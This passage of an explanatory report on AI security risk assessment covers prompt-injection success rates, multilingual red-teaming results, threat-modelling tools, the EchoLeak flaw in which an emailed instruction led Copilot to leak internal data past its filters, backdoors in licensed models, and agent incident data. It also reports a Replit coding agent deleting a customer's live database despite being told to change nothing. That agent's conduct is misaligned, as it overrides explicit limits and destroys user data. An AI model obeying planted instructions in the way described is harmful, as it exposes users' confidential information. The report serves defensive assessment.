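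A company that licensed Fable 5.1 for coding would therefore depend partly on a model it had not chosen. Someone who tested Fable 5.1 alone would have missed the weakness, which is a good reason to test the whole deployment. Because a second model is involved, the table also doesn't cleanly compare one model's behaviour in different settings.

The success rate also depends heavily on the attacker. In the first coding test, Claude Sonnet 5 answered every request itself, and 0.3% of attempts succeeded without added safeguards. Gray Swan then trained its attacking software for longer and on more varied attacks, and the rate on the same 40 scenarios rose to 19.47%. Anthropic considers these tests unusually favourable to the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make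 them more likely to be noticed.

The settings do not always rank in the same order. On the newer benchmark from Gray Swan's contests, Fable 5.1 was weakest in computer use. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 4.1% of computer-use cases, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in other tasks with tools. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. In computer use, the first attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a breach reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the chance of a breach within 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

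Across all the models in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, attacks succeeded most often in tasks with tools (4.82%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%). The researchers suggest that coding's rate may have been lower because its scenarios looked more like the examples developers use in safety training. An assessor who ranks two products by setting alone can't expect the ranking to hold for the next model or the next set of attacks.

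The attacker's route seems to have a more consistent effect. In the 2025 contest, the average success rate was 5.7% for direct prompt injection and 27.1% for indirect. Both averages are higher than the 3.4% implied by the contest's overall totals, so they are more useful for comparing the two routes than for estimating the chance that one attempt works. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OpenAI's own tests, with few failures when attacks came through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content. This gives the insurer a reason to worry more about the email assistant than the website chatbot, even before considering what each can do.

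The choice of supplier also matters. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1. The chance was 9.2% against the best model from any other developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Gray Swan ran these tests, but Anthropic published the comparison, and it is unclear whether the other developers' models had extra safeguards on.

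When VentureBeat reviewed the safety documents available in spring 2026, Anthropic had published injection tests for four settings, OpenAI for one and Google for none. Most of the evidence about how rates change between settings therefore comes from Anthropic's models.

### Differences between languages

In January 2026, Singapore's IMDA brought together more than 80 people from 14 countries to attack seven simulated applications and extract a secret from each. Participants had three hours, half for the English versions and half for the same challenges in a language of their own country, such as Khmer, Hindi or Vietnamese. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates for four broad kinds of attack.

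| What the attack exploited | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to recognise the same intent in different wording | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| The way a model splits text into units | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Social and cultural conventions | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Tasks that displaced the application's instructions | 46.28% | 47.25% |

Every participant extracted at least one secret in English and one in the regional language, which again suggests that susceptibility is widespread. The rates differ most for attacks on how a model splits text, which worked more than twice as often in regional languages. Attacks through social conventions worked more often in English, and the rates in the last row were nearly the same, so English was not safer against every type of attack.

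Individual cases sometimes differed far more than the averages. Extracting one application's secret took 58 attempts in English and one in Khmer. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) puts the time at just over an hour in English and no time at all in Khmer.

The high absolute rates are weak evidence about commercial products, because IMDA used only two models, both fairly small, and at least one application instructed the model not to worry about security. Practice on one version may also have helped participants with the other. The comparison is still useful to an insurer whose website chatbot serves customers in several languages, because a test in English does not measure the success rate in the other languages.

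### From one attempt to many

If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the public contest, the lowest rate of any model. If attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others, an attacker with that chance per attempt would have about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000.

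Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a different Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks and counted successes after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

| Attempts | Prediction if independent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts and badly for 100. The most likely explanation is that some targets are easy and others are very resistant, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a resistant one. The coding results for Fable 5.1 show the same pattern. With safeguards on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in about 98% of scenarios after 200 attempts, but Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in only 18 of the 40 scenarios (45%).

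Suppose that attacks on the insurer's ten products succeed 10% of the time on average. If every product has a 10% chance of failing each time, ten attempts on any one of them have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But the average would also be 10% if one product always failed and the other nine never did. The insurer could then remove the whole problem by repairing that product, but it would have to test the products separately to find it.

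Even a low success rate becomes serious when a product accepts unlimited attempts. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. Dziemian and colleagues note that agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. Most of those inputs will be harmless, so the formula should count only the attacks, and their number depends on who wants to attack the product and can reach it.

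### Predictive models

None of these tests covers models that only forecast or classify. A model that predicts equipment failures from vibration readings doesn't follow written instructions, so it isn't open to prompt injection, but it can still be open to evasion and poisoning.

An attacker who cannot influence the model, its input or its training data cannot carry out either attack. In the formula, *n* is then zero, so the chance of success is also zero, even if a crafted input would easily fool the model. NIST's maintenance model is much closer to this situation than its recruitment model, which has to accept CVs from anyone.

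The maintenance model is safe from these attacks only while it stays isolated. Ordinary network and account controls keep intruders away from its sensors and repair records, so a baseline that includes them protects the model even if nobody has tested it against crafted inputs. These controls would not detect that a model had been poisoned before it was delivered.

### Susceptibility, rate and reach

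The contests and NCSC's explanation together make a convincing case that every language model is vulnerable to prompt injection. They do not show that an attacker can reach the vulnerability in every deployment, because the organisers gave every participant a way to attack the model. They also do not show that the expected harm is always large enough to act on, since an attack success rate does not measure impact.

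An insurer can therefore reasonably require all ten product teams to assume that their model may follow a planted instruction, and to limit its permissions to match. But the insurer should not copy one attack success rate into all ten risk assessments. A supplier's published figure is a fair starting point only for a product with the same model, fallback, safeguards and language as the test, and the insurer would still have to estimate how many attackers will try.

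## Can assessors tell in advance which threats matter?

Use-case-specific assessment depends on correctly judging which threats do not apply. Wrongly keeping a threat on the list wastes some money, but wrongly removing one leaves the product unprotected against it, and the assessor may never find out because nobody tests for an attack that the assessment has ruled out. Researchers have studied how people make this judgement and have tried to automate it, but they have much less evidence about how often it is right.

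### Why practitioners dismiss attacks

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning, using an anonymous questionnaire of 32 questions. The questionnaire described several attacks in two sentences each, without naming them, and asked how relevant each one was and why. The table gives the most common reasons for calling an attack irrelevant, with the number of replies.

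| Attack | Reasons for calling it irrelevant |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | Outsiders cannot reach the training data (14)<br>Not relevant to this use (9)<br>No credible attacker (8) |
| Evasion | Outsiders cannot reach the input data (11)<br>Not relevant to this use (10)<br>No credible attacker (7) |
| Membership inference | Not relevant to this use (10)<br>The data is not sensitive (9)<br>No reason given (4) |
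| Model stealing | Not relevant to this use (13)<br>Outsiders cannot query the model (7)<br>Hard to do (4) |

One participant in a study by Grosse and colleagues dismissed poisoning because the organisation's training data came from clinical studies that it ran itself. Others dismissed model stealing because they replaced their models so often that a copy would soon be worthless. These considerations are much the same as those in OWASP's decision tree. Grosse and colleagues conclude that threat modelling should always consider a system's specific context.

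The researchers recorded participants' reasons but did not check them against the participants' systems, and some of the reasons were wrong. In five replies, participants dismissed evasion by referring to the training data, although evasion alters the input to a model that has already been trained. The researchers also included an attack they had made up. Some participants rated it highly relevant, though it scored lower overall than the real attacks.

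The 40 participants who reported knowledge of adversarial attacks were significantly more concerned about the real attacks than the other 99 were. Having a technical job made no significant difference. Knowledge may increase concern, or people who are already concerned may learn more, but either way the length of a product's threat list could depend on who assesses it. Experience does little to correct mistakes, because only five participants described adversarial attacks on their own systems, and two of those five doubted that the attacks were deliberate.

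A year later, the same group surveyed 271 practitioners about access instead of opinions. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports that 71.6% considered their training data inaccessible to outsiders. Yet about 42% of those practitioners took at least some of their data from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from such sources. An attacker who can alter the public source doesn't need access to the company's copy. Almost half of all participants (48.1%) also fine-tuned models from other organisations, which could already contain a backdoor. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning in 2022 can therefore be true without ruling out the attack.

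Assessors who copy threats from academic papers will also overestimate some of them. In the 2023 survey, all six attacks that the researchers examined were possible in some participants' systems, but academic studies often assumed that attackers had more access than real systems give them. Most studies of poisoning altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, while participants tended to take either a large share of their data from public sources or none. 36.5% of participants allowed outsiders no queries to their models, and about 15% allowed unlimited queries.

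Both surveys are now dated. The second ran from April to July 2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence of how well people assess language-model assistants.

### Scoring threats automatically

If few assessors know the attacks well, software might supply the knowledge. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, describe a tool that ranks adversarial threats for people who know their own system but not the research on attacking it. It has three inputs:

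- A questionnaire about the system, completed with a particular attacker in mind, such as an employee or a customer. It covers what the system does, how easily the attacker could meet each condition for an attack, and how bad each result would be. ChatGPT rewords the questions to fit the system.
- A list of attacks, prepared with expert help, that links each one to the conditions it needs and the harm it does.
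- A database of success rates that a language model extracted from academic papers. The researchers checked 50 records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8.

The owner's answers about conditions and harm become numbers from 0 to 1. FRAME multiplies the scores for all the conditions an attack needs to get its feasibility, rescales the result, and then calculates

likelihood = rescaled feasibility × success rate

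risk score = 10 × likelihood × impact

It calculates separate likelihoods for digital attacks and physical ones, such as a sticker on a road sign. It then combines them as 1 − (1 − digital)(1 − physical). Likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.1 combine to 0.46, and with an impact of 0.9 the risk score is about 4.1 out of 10.

The printed formula for impact appears to contain a mistake. It multiplies the values of (1 − severity) for each kind of harm, so the result falls as the harm gets worse, but Shapira and colleagues state that it rises. Subtracting the product from 1 would do what they describe. For a single harm with a severity of 0.9, the printed formula gives 0.1 and the corrected one gives 0.9.

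A more serious difficulty is that one answer of zero removes a threat altogether. The rescaling, which uses a logarithm, makes that answer more important than any other:

rescaled feasibility = (log(*F* + *ε*) − min) / (max − min)

*F* is the feasibility of the attack, *ε* is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and min and max are the lowest and highest values of log(*F* + *ε*) among all the attacks. Suppose *ε* is 0.001 and the other attacks range from impossible (0) to easy (1). If the owner raises the feasibility of an attack from 0 to 0.1, the rescaled figure rises from 0 to 0.67. Raising it again to 0.2 adds only another 0.10. Confusing "hard" with "very hard" therefore has a fairly small effect on the result, while wrongly rating an attack "impossible" has a large one. An owner who overlooked a public data source would make that second mistake about poisoning.

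Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems, including one that ranks product reviews, one that detects malware in email and one that steers traffic in a mobile network. The people who worked on each system completed the questionnaire and then said whether they agreed with the highest-ranked threats. Three experts in adversarial attacks discussed each system together and gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy. For the top five threats in each system, the average scores were 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance.

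The experts gave these high marks after seeing FRAME's rankings, and they agreed their ratings as a group. People who see a plausible list first are likely to judge it more kindly than if they had first written their own. The detailed ratings also covered only the top five threats, so the test could easily have missed a threat that a wrong zero had removed. A stronger test would have had each expert list the threats independently and then counted how many FRAME left out. None of the six systems was an assistant that reads and acts on other people's messages, so the insurer can't assume the results apply to its email assistant.

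### What "internal" leaves out

Assessors often use a label such as "internal" to answer several of these questions at once, as IMDA did when it ranked leaks and adversarial prompts lower for its medical chatbot. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files, was internal in the same sense, because only people with an account in the organisation could prompt it.

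In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that an outsider could influence Copilot by sending an employee an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains the flaw, which Aim Security named in its disclosure. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email to answer it, instructions in the email could make Copilot pass internal information to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything. The flaw exposed whatever Copilot could read on that employee's behalf, potentially including confidential messages and documents.

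Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw against customers. EchoLeak therefore shows only that such a route existed in a widely used product.

It was wrong to assume that controlling who can use an assistant also controls who can influence it. Nor was it safe to assume that Copilot's inability to send emails by itself would prevent leaks, because the attack got information out another way. An assessor could ask who can question an assistant, who can write anything it reads, and where its output can go, rather than whether it is internal. For Copilot, the answers were employees, anyone who could email them, and a server outside the organisation.

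A well-informed assessor could have foreseen this. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, where the attack also began with an email. A researcher found it in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it that July. Assessors using OWASP's method would also check whether outsiders can supply text to the model. So EchoLeak is stronger evidence against labelling a system "internal" than against assessing each use case. It also doesn't support a baseline of standard filters, because Copilot already had a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on outside links, and the researchers got past both.

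*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar flaw, since fixed, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Stolen information would have left through the provider's servers, so the victim's organisation might have seen no trace of the theft on its own computers.

Assessors disagreed about how severe EchoLeak was even after they knew how it worked. Microsoft gave it a CVSS base score of 9.3, which is critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is high. Both agreed that an attacker could exploit it over a network without an account or any action by the user. If experts can differ this much about a known flaw, their forecasts about undiscovered flaws are unlikely to be more precise.

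### Agents whose activities nobody can list

Copilot's assessors at least knew roughly what it was for, whereas a general-purpose agent chooses its own steps towards whatever goal a user sets. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, points out that conventional risk management requires a full list of a system's activities before anyone approves it, but that a broad agent's possible activities are "not enumerable". The study reports that many agents never get beyond experiments because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise.

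An agent that can choose any of ten tools at each of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences, even before counting differences in the data it will handle. Organisations usually respond by restricting the agent until it fits an ordinary assessment. This works for procedural tasks such as sorting forms, but it removes much of the flexibility that made the agent attractive.

Assessors can avoid part of the problem by examining what an agent's tools allow rather than predicting what the agent will do with them. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Checking each group for OWASP's "lethal trifecta" (untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out) would be tedious but possible, and assessors could automate much of it. The check could establish that no sequence can leak data by that route, though it would not reveal which harmful sequence is likely.

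Even this check assumes that the list of tools stays the same. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that agents can combine tools, data sources and other agents while running, so the conditions behind an incident "may never have existed during development or testing". They therefore want organisations to record more about an agent's actions and memory so that others can learn from incidents. The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually.

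Reid and colleagues suggest two other ways to assess a general-purpose agent. The agent could submit each plan for approval, so that assessors judge the plan rather than the agent. Or the organisation could treat it like an apprentice and extend its responsibilities as evidence of good work accumulates. Plan approval depends on reviewers keeping up, and Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers with too many requests begin to approve them by reflex. Unlike an apprentice, an agent cannot be disciplined or held answerable. A good record is also weak evidence of security, because an agent can handle a thousand emails without receiving one meant to deceive it.

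An organisation can even be wrong about which agents it is assessing. Reid and colleagues warn that a service designed to talk to people becomes part of a larger system when a customer or supplier sends an agent instead. This could happen to the insurer's website chatbot without the insurer changing anything or receiving notice.

### Models that end up in unknown products

Model developers have a similar problem, because they can't foresee every product that will use their models. Their customers can't see how the developers trained those models. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel argue in *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) that analysing attacks product by product handles this badly. The analyst has to trace each attack through every part of the system, including parts that belong to someone else, and then start again for the next one.

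They propose starting from the assets, meaning the things an attacker would want to read, change or block. They identify eight types, including datasets, model parameters, inputs and outputs. For each vulnerability, the analyst records how much power it would give an attacker over an asset. The scale is finer than the usual division into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, an attacker who can "contribute" can add material to an asset without being able to read the rest of it, which is enough for an outsider to plant instructions in a prompt.

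A separate catalogue lists the minimum powers that each attack requires. Software can compare the two lists. If researchers discover another attack, the analyst adds it to the catalogue and reruns the comparison without analysing the product again. Analysts can use the same catalogue for other products.

For external components, the analyst writes down and justifies an assumption about what attackers could have done to them. The table applies this to a backdoor planted by an outsider in the insurer's licensed model.

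| The attacker must be able to | Policy summariser | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Add material to the training data | Assume yes, because the supplier trains on public web pages | Assume yes, for the same reason |
| Put the trigger phrase in an input | No, because only staff write the documents | Yes, by sending an email |
| Carry out the attack | No | Yes |

The first row is the same for every product that uses the model, so the insurer needs to research it only once. The second row is specific to each product.

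This division of labour is sensible, but it still requires judgement. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues allow an analyst to trust a component more because its producer is reputable or because many people use it. Popularity is a weak reason to rule out a backdoor, since a model can behave normally for all its users until someone supplies the trigger. Records of where the model and its data came from are better evidence, if the supplier will share them. The researchers demonstrate their method in a single case study, on a system that answers questions from company documents, which can show that the method is workable but not how many threats it would miss.

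### Wrong rankings from risk matrices

An assessor who has identified the right threats can still rank them wrongly. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people favour these matrices when they have little data, as is usual with attacks on AI.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed risk matrices mathematically and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

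Suppose the insurer uses a matrix that classes likelihood and impact as either low or high. Likelihood is high above 50%, and impact is high above £500,000. A risk is rated low if neither is high, medium if one is, and high if both are.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | £100,000 | Medium | £65,000 |
| B | 37% | £380,000 | Low | £140,600 |
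| C | 10% | £650,000 | Medium | £65,000 |

B's expected loss is more than twice that of either of the other risks, but an insurer that followed the matrix's ratings would deal with B last. Choosing at random whether to put A or B first would give the right order half the time.

Errors like this are most likely when the more harmful events are also less probable, as in the table. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's analysis, notes that this pattern is quite common. It could easily occur with AI products. Many people try to make a public chatbot say something embarrassing, but few can mount an attack that exposes a whole database.

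Even the way a scale is numbered can reverse a ranking. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), summarising a review of 30 papers in its field, reports that authors number their scales in different ways. Suppose 5 is the worst score, and one risk scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact while another scores 3 for both. Multiplying the scores gives 8 and 9, so the second risk looks worse. If the scale is reversed so that 1 is the worst score, the first risk scores 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact, and the second still scores 3 for both. The products are still 8 and 9, but the lower one is now worse, so the first risk takes priority.

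Ratings in words also don't show how much larger one risk is than another. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns about this problem when one risk is many times larger than the rest. In the invented figures at the start, the email assistant had 900 times the risk of the policy summariser, but a matrix might rate them only as "high" and "low".

Rough numbers would avoid most of these errors. The insurer can see that B should come first whether its likelihood is 30% or 37%. But someone still has to supply the estimates, and correct arithmetic won't fix a bad one. GovTech Singapore's separate minimums for likelihood and impact have a related fault, so the problem affects layered assessment as well as purely use-case-specific assessment.

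### A baseline is also a forecast

A supporter of use-case-specific assessment can reply that a baseline also depends on prediction, because whoever chooses its controls has to judge which attacks to expect. NIST built assumptions about typical systems into its baselines, and BSI built assumptions about typical threats into its modules. Each agency made one forecast for thousands of organisations it had not examined.

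Whether one shared forecast is safer than many separate ones depends on what happens when the shared forecast is wrong. Suppose a threat matters in all ten of the insurer's products, and any given assessor has a 10% chance of overlooking it.

| | One decision for all ten | Ten independent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unprotected products | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one is unprotected | 10% | 65% |
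| Chance that all ten are unprotected | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

The insurer should prefer the shared decision if an attacker can use any weak product to reach the rest. Separate decisions are safer if the products are well isolated from each other and the insurer could survive losing one but not all of them.

In practice, separate decisions are rarely independent. Ten teams that use the same questionnaire, and that all regard "internal" as a reason to dismiss attacks, could easily make the same mistake ten times, so their ten assessments would provide little of the protection that variety is supposed to give. A published baseline is also probably more likely than an average assessment to cover a given threat, because it draws on more expertise and many reviewers.

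However, they are slower to correct a mistake. A team can reassess its own product in a week, while NIST has been working on its AI overlays for more than a year. Central correction is fast only when the organisation making the correction also runs the software. Microsoft could protect every Copilot customer from EchoLeak at once, without their having to do anything, but a revised baseline protects an organisation only after that organisation puts it into practice.

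NIST at least published its assumptions, so an organisation can check whether they hold for its own systems. Teams that assess their own products could record why they dismissed a threat, much as system owners at the US Department of Defense do when they depart from a control. For example, a team that dismisses prompt injection could write "Only our staff write the documents this model reads", which a later reader can check, instead of just "not applicable".

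## Do real attacks exploit the model or ordinary security failures?

Whoever writes a baseline or assesses a product is forecasting attacks, and past attacks are the obvious check on both kinds of forecast. Common controls such as two-step login and prompt software updates act mainly on ordinary security threats, so how much they achieve depends on where the harm comes from. Let *h* be the share of all harm that comes through ordinary failures. If common controls prevent a share *e* of that harm, and a share *f* of the harm that comes through the model, the proportion they prevent overall is

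*he* + (1 − *h*)*f*

If *e* is 80% and *f* is 10%, both invented values, the controls prevent 73% of all harm when ordinary failures cause 90% of it, but only 24% when ordinary failures cause 20%. Nobody has measured *h* directly. Most of the evidence consists of incident counts, and one incident can do more harm than a hundred others.

### What researchers believed before 2025

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarises a July 2022 meeting on attacks on AI, where Georgetown and Stanford universities brought together security practitioners, researchers, lawyers and officials. The participants concluded that most attacks had taken place in research settings, though there was some evidence of real hackers exploiting deep-learning systems. They expected more attacks as AI spread, especially where defeating a model would make money for a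 criminal or give a state a strategic advantage. Spammers had already been using cruder versions of these attacks to evade filters for decades.

Musser and colleagues also explained why so few real attacks were on record. Most information came from academics, security companies and firms testing their own systems. Nobody kept a standard record of models, datasets and their weaknesses, so nobody knew how widespread a vulnerable model or dataset was. Many security teams lack the machine learning knowledge needed to detect some attacks, and organisations that did notice an attack rarely disclosed it. The small number of known attacks was therefore weak evidence that attacks were rare.

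Many evasion attacks in academic papers rely on gradients, calculations that show which small changes to an input would most alter a model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers use much simpler tactics, and that security practitioners had therefore not made defences against adversarial attacks a priority.

Apruzzese and colleagues reported at a 2023 conference that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that involved such calculations. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning model detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the model was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the model's training data. The researchers examined a small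 subset of the rest and found techniques known for decades.

This sample could easily have missed the attacks the researchers were looking for. It contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The detector would have labeled a well-made adversarial page "safe" with high confidence, so the experts would never have seen it. The researchers conceded that they could not yet prove their claim.

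Apruzzese and colleagues are more persuasive about cost, which researchers usually measure by counting an attack's queries. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first, and the winning team submitted last. Both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. A criminal who is paying for people's time might well prefer the third-placed team's method. Of the 88 papers on adversarial attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

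A simple attack can still exploit the model, however. If an old trick gets a phishing page past a detector, the attacker has carried out an evasion attack without doing any mathematics. The evidence from before 2025 suggests that real attackers choose simple methods, but it doesn't show that they avoid attacking models. Prompt injection has since given them an easy way to do so that requires only writing instructions in ordinary language.

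*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) supports part of the sceptics' case. It reviews supposedly real attacks, most of them from a list kept by the American nonprofit MITRE. Academics carried out some of them without malice, even against products in use, so it was unclear who would want to attempt them for gain. Real attacks did occur, but participants in Grosse and colleagues' first survey seemed more worried about ordinary threats.

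### Breaches and incidents in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent survey is IBM's annual study of data breaches, which the Ponemon Institute conducts. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of them had a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were misconfigured cloud services that affected AI workloads and compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces through which programs communicate). IBM describes both as weaknesses in the systems around the AI.

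These two causes account for at most 54% of breaches, because some breaches may have had both. Attacks on the model itself could still be common. The categories also don't cleanly separate attacks on the model from ordinary security failures, because an attacker could compromise a plug-in by stealing a password or by planting instructions in what it reads.

IBM sponsored and analysed the study and sells security products, so it has an interest in making breaches look frequent and expensive. It has a less obvious interest in favouring one cause over another. A more serious limitation is that organisations can report only the breaches they have noticed, and a misconfigured server is easier to notice than a model that has followed an attacker's instructions.

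*OllamaDrama* (2026) describes attacks that researchers recorded themselves, without relying on victims' reports. They set up a honeypot, a group of decoy servers for running language models, and let anyone online use it without logging in. Attackers hid malicious code in model files, used it to mine cryptocurrency, and created fake models under the names of existing ones. Some also manipulated prompts. Because the researchers had deliberately left out access controls, attackers had little need for more difficult methods. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what can follow an ordinary security failure, but we can't learn much from it about how attackers would approach a server that requires a login.

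The most detailed data on the causes of incidents are about agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. It counts an incident only if a language-model agent used a tool to do something that was harmful or that gave an attacker what they wanted. It excludes research prototypes but includes demonstrations of attacks on released products.

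AI agents did most of the collecting and checking. They compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account of what went wrong. They confirmed 168 incidents as recorded and 76 after a correction. Two records conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. The researchers then applied further criteria, which left 199 eligible incidents. Only 29 of these relied on news reports alone.

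The causes of real harm were very different from the attacks that researchers demonstrated.

| | Incidents with real-world harm | Demonstrated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 62 | None |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 76 |
| Another kind of attack | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 72 | 89 |

In 62 of the 72 harmful incidents, nobody attacked the agent. It did what its task called for and ran into an ordinary hazard. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the database behind a customer's live site, although the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. The report attributed the deletion to the setup, in which development work and the live site shared a database.

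Wang and colleagues tested such explanations by rebuilding incidents offline, once with the blamed cause and once without it. When the Replit rebuild ran software tests on the live database, current models wiped the data in about half the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, the data survived all 15 sessions. Across all the rebuilds, agents based on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions when the blamed cause was present and in at most 1% when it was absent. These results show that the blamed causes can produce the harm, but the researchers could not confirm what happened in each original incident because they had no access to the companies' logs.

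### What the missing reports could change

Public reports probably understate how often prompt injection attacks happen, because the victim of a leak through an AI assistant may never find out about it, whereas the owner of a deleted database soon notices. Researchers have a strong incentive to publish successful prompt injections, which helps explain the 76 demonstrations. EchoLeak, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, was one such demonstration.

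Based on the counts in the table, harmful prompt injections would have to be 31 times less likely than harmful accidents to become public (62 ÷ 2) for the two to be equally common. That seems a large reporting bias, even for an attack that is hard to detect. For prompt injections to be as common as all other attacks on agents, they would only have to be four times less likely to become public (8 ÷ 2), which is quite plausible. With so few cases, one or two more reports would change the second ratio considerably.

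Accidents probably cause more known incidents than attacks do, but the data are not enough to determine which attacks are most common. The data also cover only agents, so they would exclude an attack that fooled a fraud detector or a hiring model.

Accidents fall outside security in the narrow sense, but some of the same controls limit them. Wang and colleagues advise agent developers to keep production credentials out of an agent's reach, which would protect a database whether the agent makes a mistake or is hijacked. This control is a good candidate for a common minimum.

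Another result from the same paper favours separate assessment. After each tool's output, the researchers added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would delete the live database. Harm fell for all five models, in one case to 2%. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%. An organisation can write the useful warning only if it knows what is dangerous in that deployment.

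### Does a fixed minimum work in ordinary security?

Since 2014, Britain has run Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that sets a fixed minimum for ordinary security. It covers five groups of technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, access control and malware protection. Organisations assess themselves for the basic certificate, while the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. The scheme is meant to stop common internet attacks by people using easily available tools.

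DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites two technical studies by Such and colleagues. In 2015, they analysed 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. The Cyber Essentials controls mitigated 99% of them, and none were mitigated without the controls. In 2019, they studied 20 small and medium-sized firms and identified 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one firm. The controls fully mitigated 69% of these, partly mitigated 29% and failed to mitigate 1.5%, or about two vulnerabilities.

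These studies compare the same vulnerabilities with and without the controls, so differences between careful and careless firms cannot explain the result. But they count vulnerabilities rather than attacks, and an attacker needs only one way in. The two vulnerabilities that remained could matter more than the other 135 if criminals favoured them. The 2019 figures are probably the better guide to practice because they come from real firms' systems.

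Insurance data come closer to measuring harm. DSIT cites an NCSC review which suggests that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. In a speech the UK government published in October 2024, the cybersecurity minister cited a newer figure of 92% as proof that the scheme works.

Neither figure proves that certification caused the difference, because firms that take security seriously are more likely to seek a certificate. If all careful firms and no careless ones were certified, and 1% of careful firms and 5% of careless ones made a claim each year, certified firms would be 80% less likely to claim even if certification had no effect. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held certificates in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, so certificate holders could easily be unusually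 careful. DSIT also found that certified organisations rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never had a certificate.

But about 35% of the scheme's users first obtained a certificate mainly because a government contract required it, so not all of them sought one because they were careful about security. In a 2023 survey, a fifth of businesses said they had all five groups of controls in place, far more than had certificates. Many uncertified firms may therefore have much the same protection as certified ones, which would make the controls look less effective in the comparison than they are.

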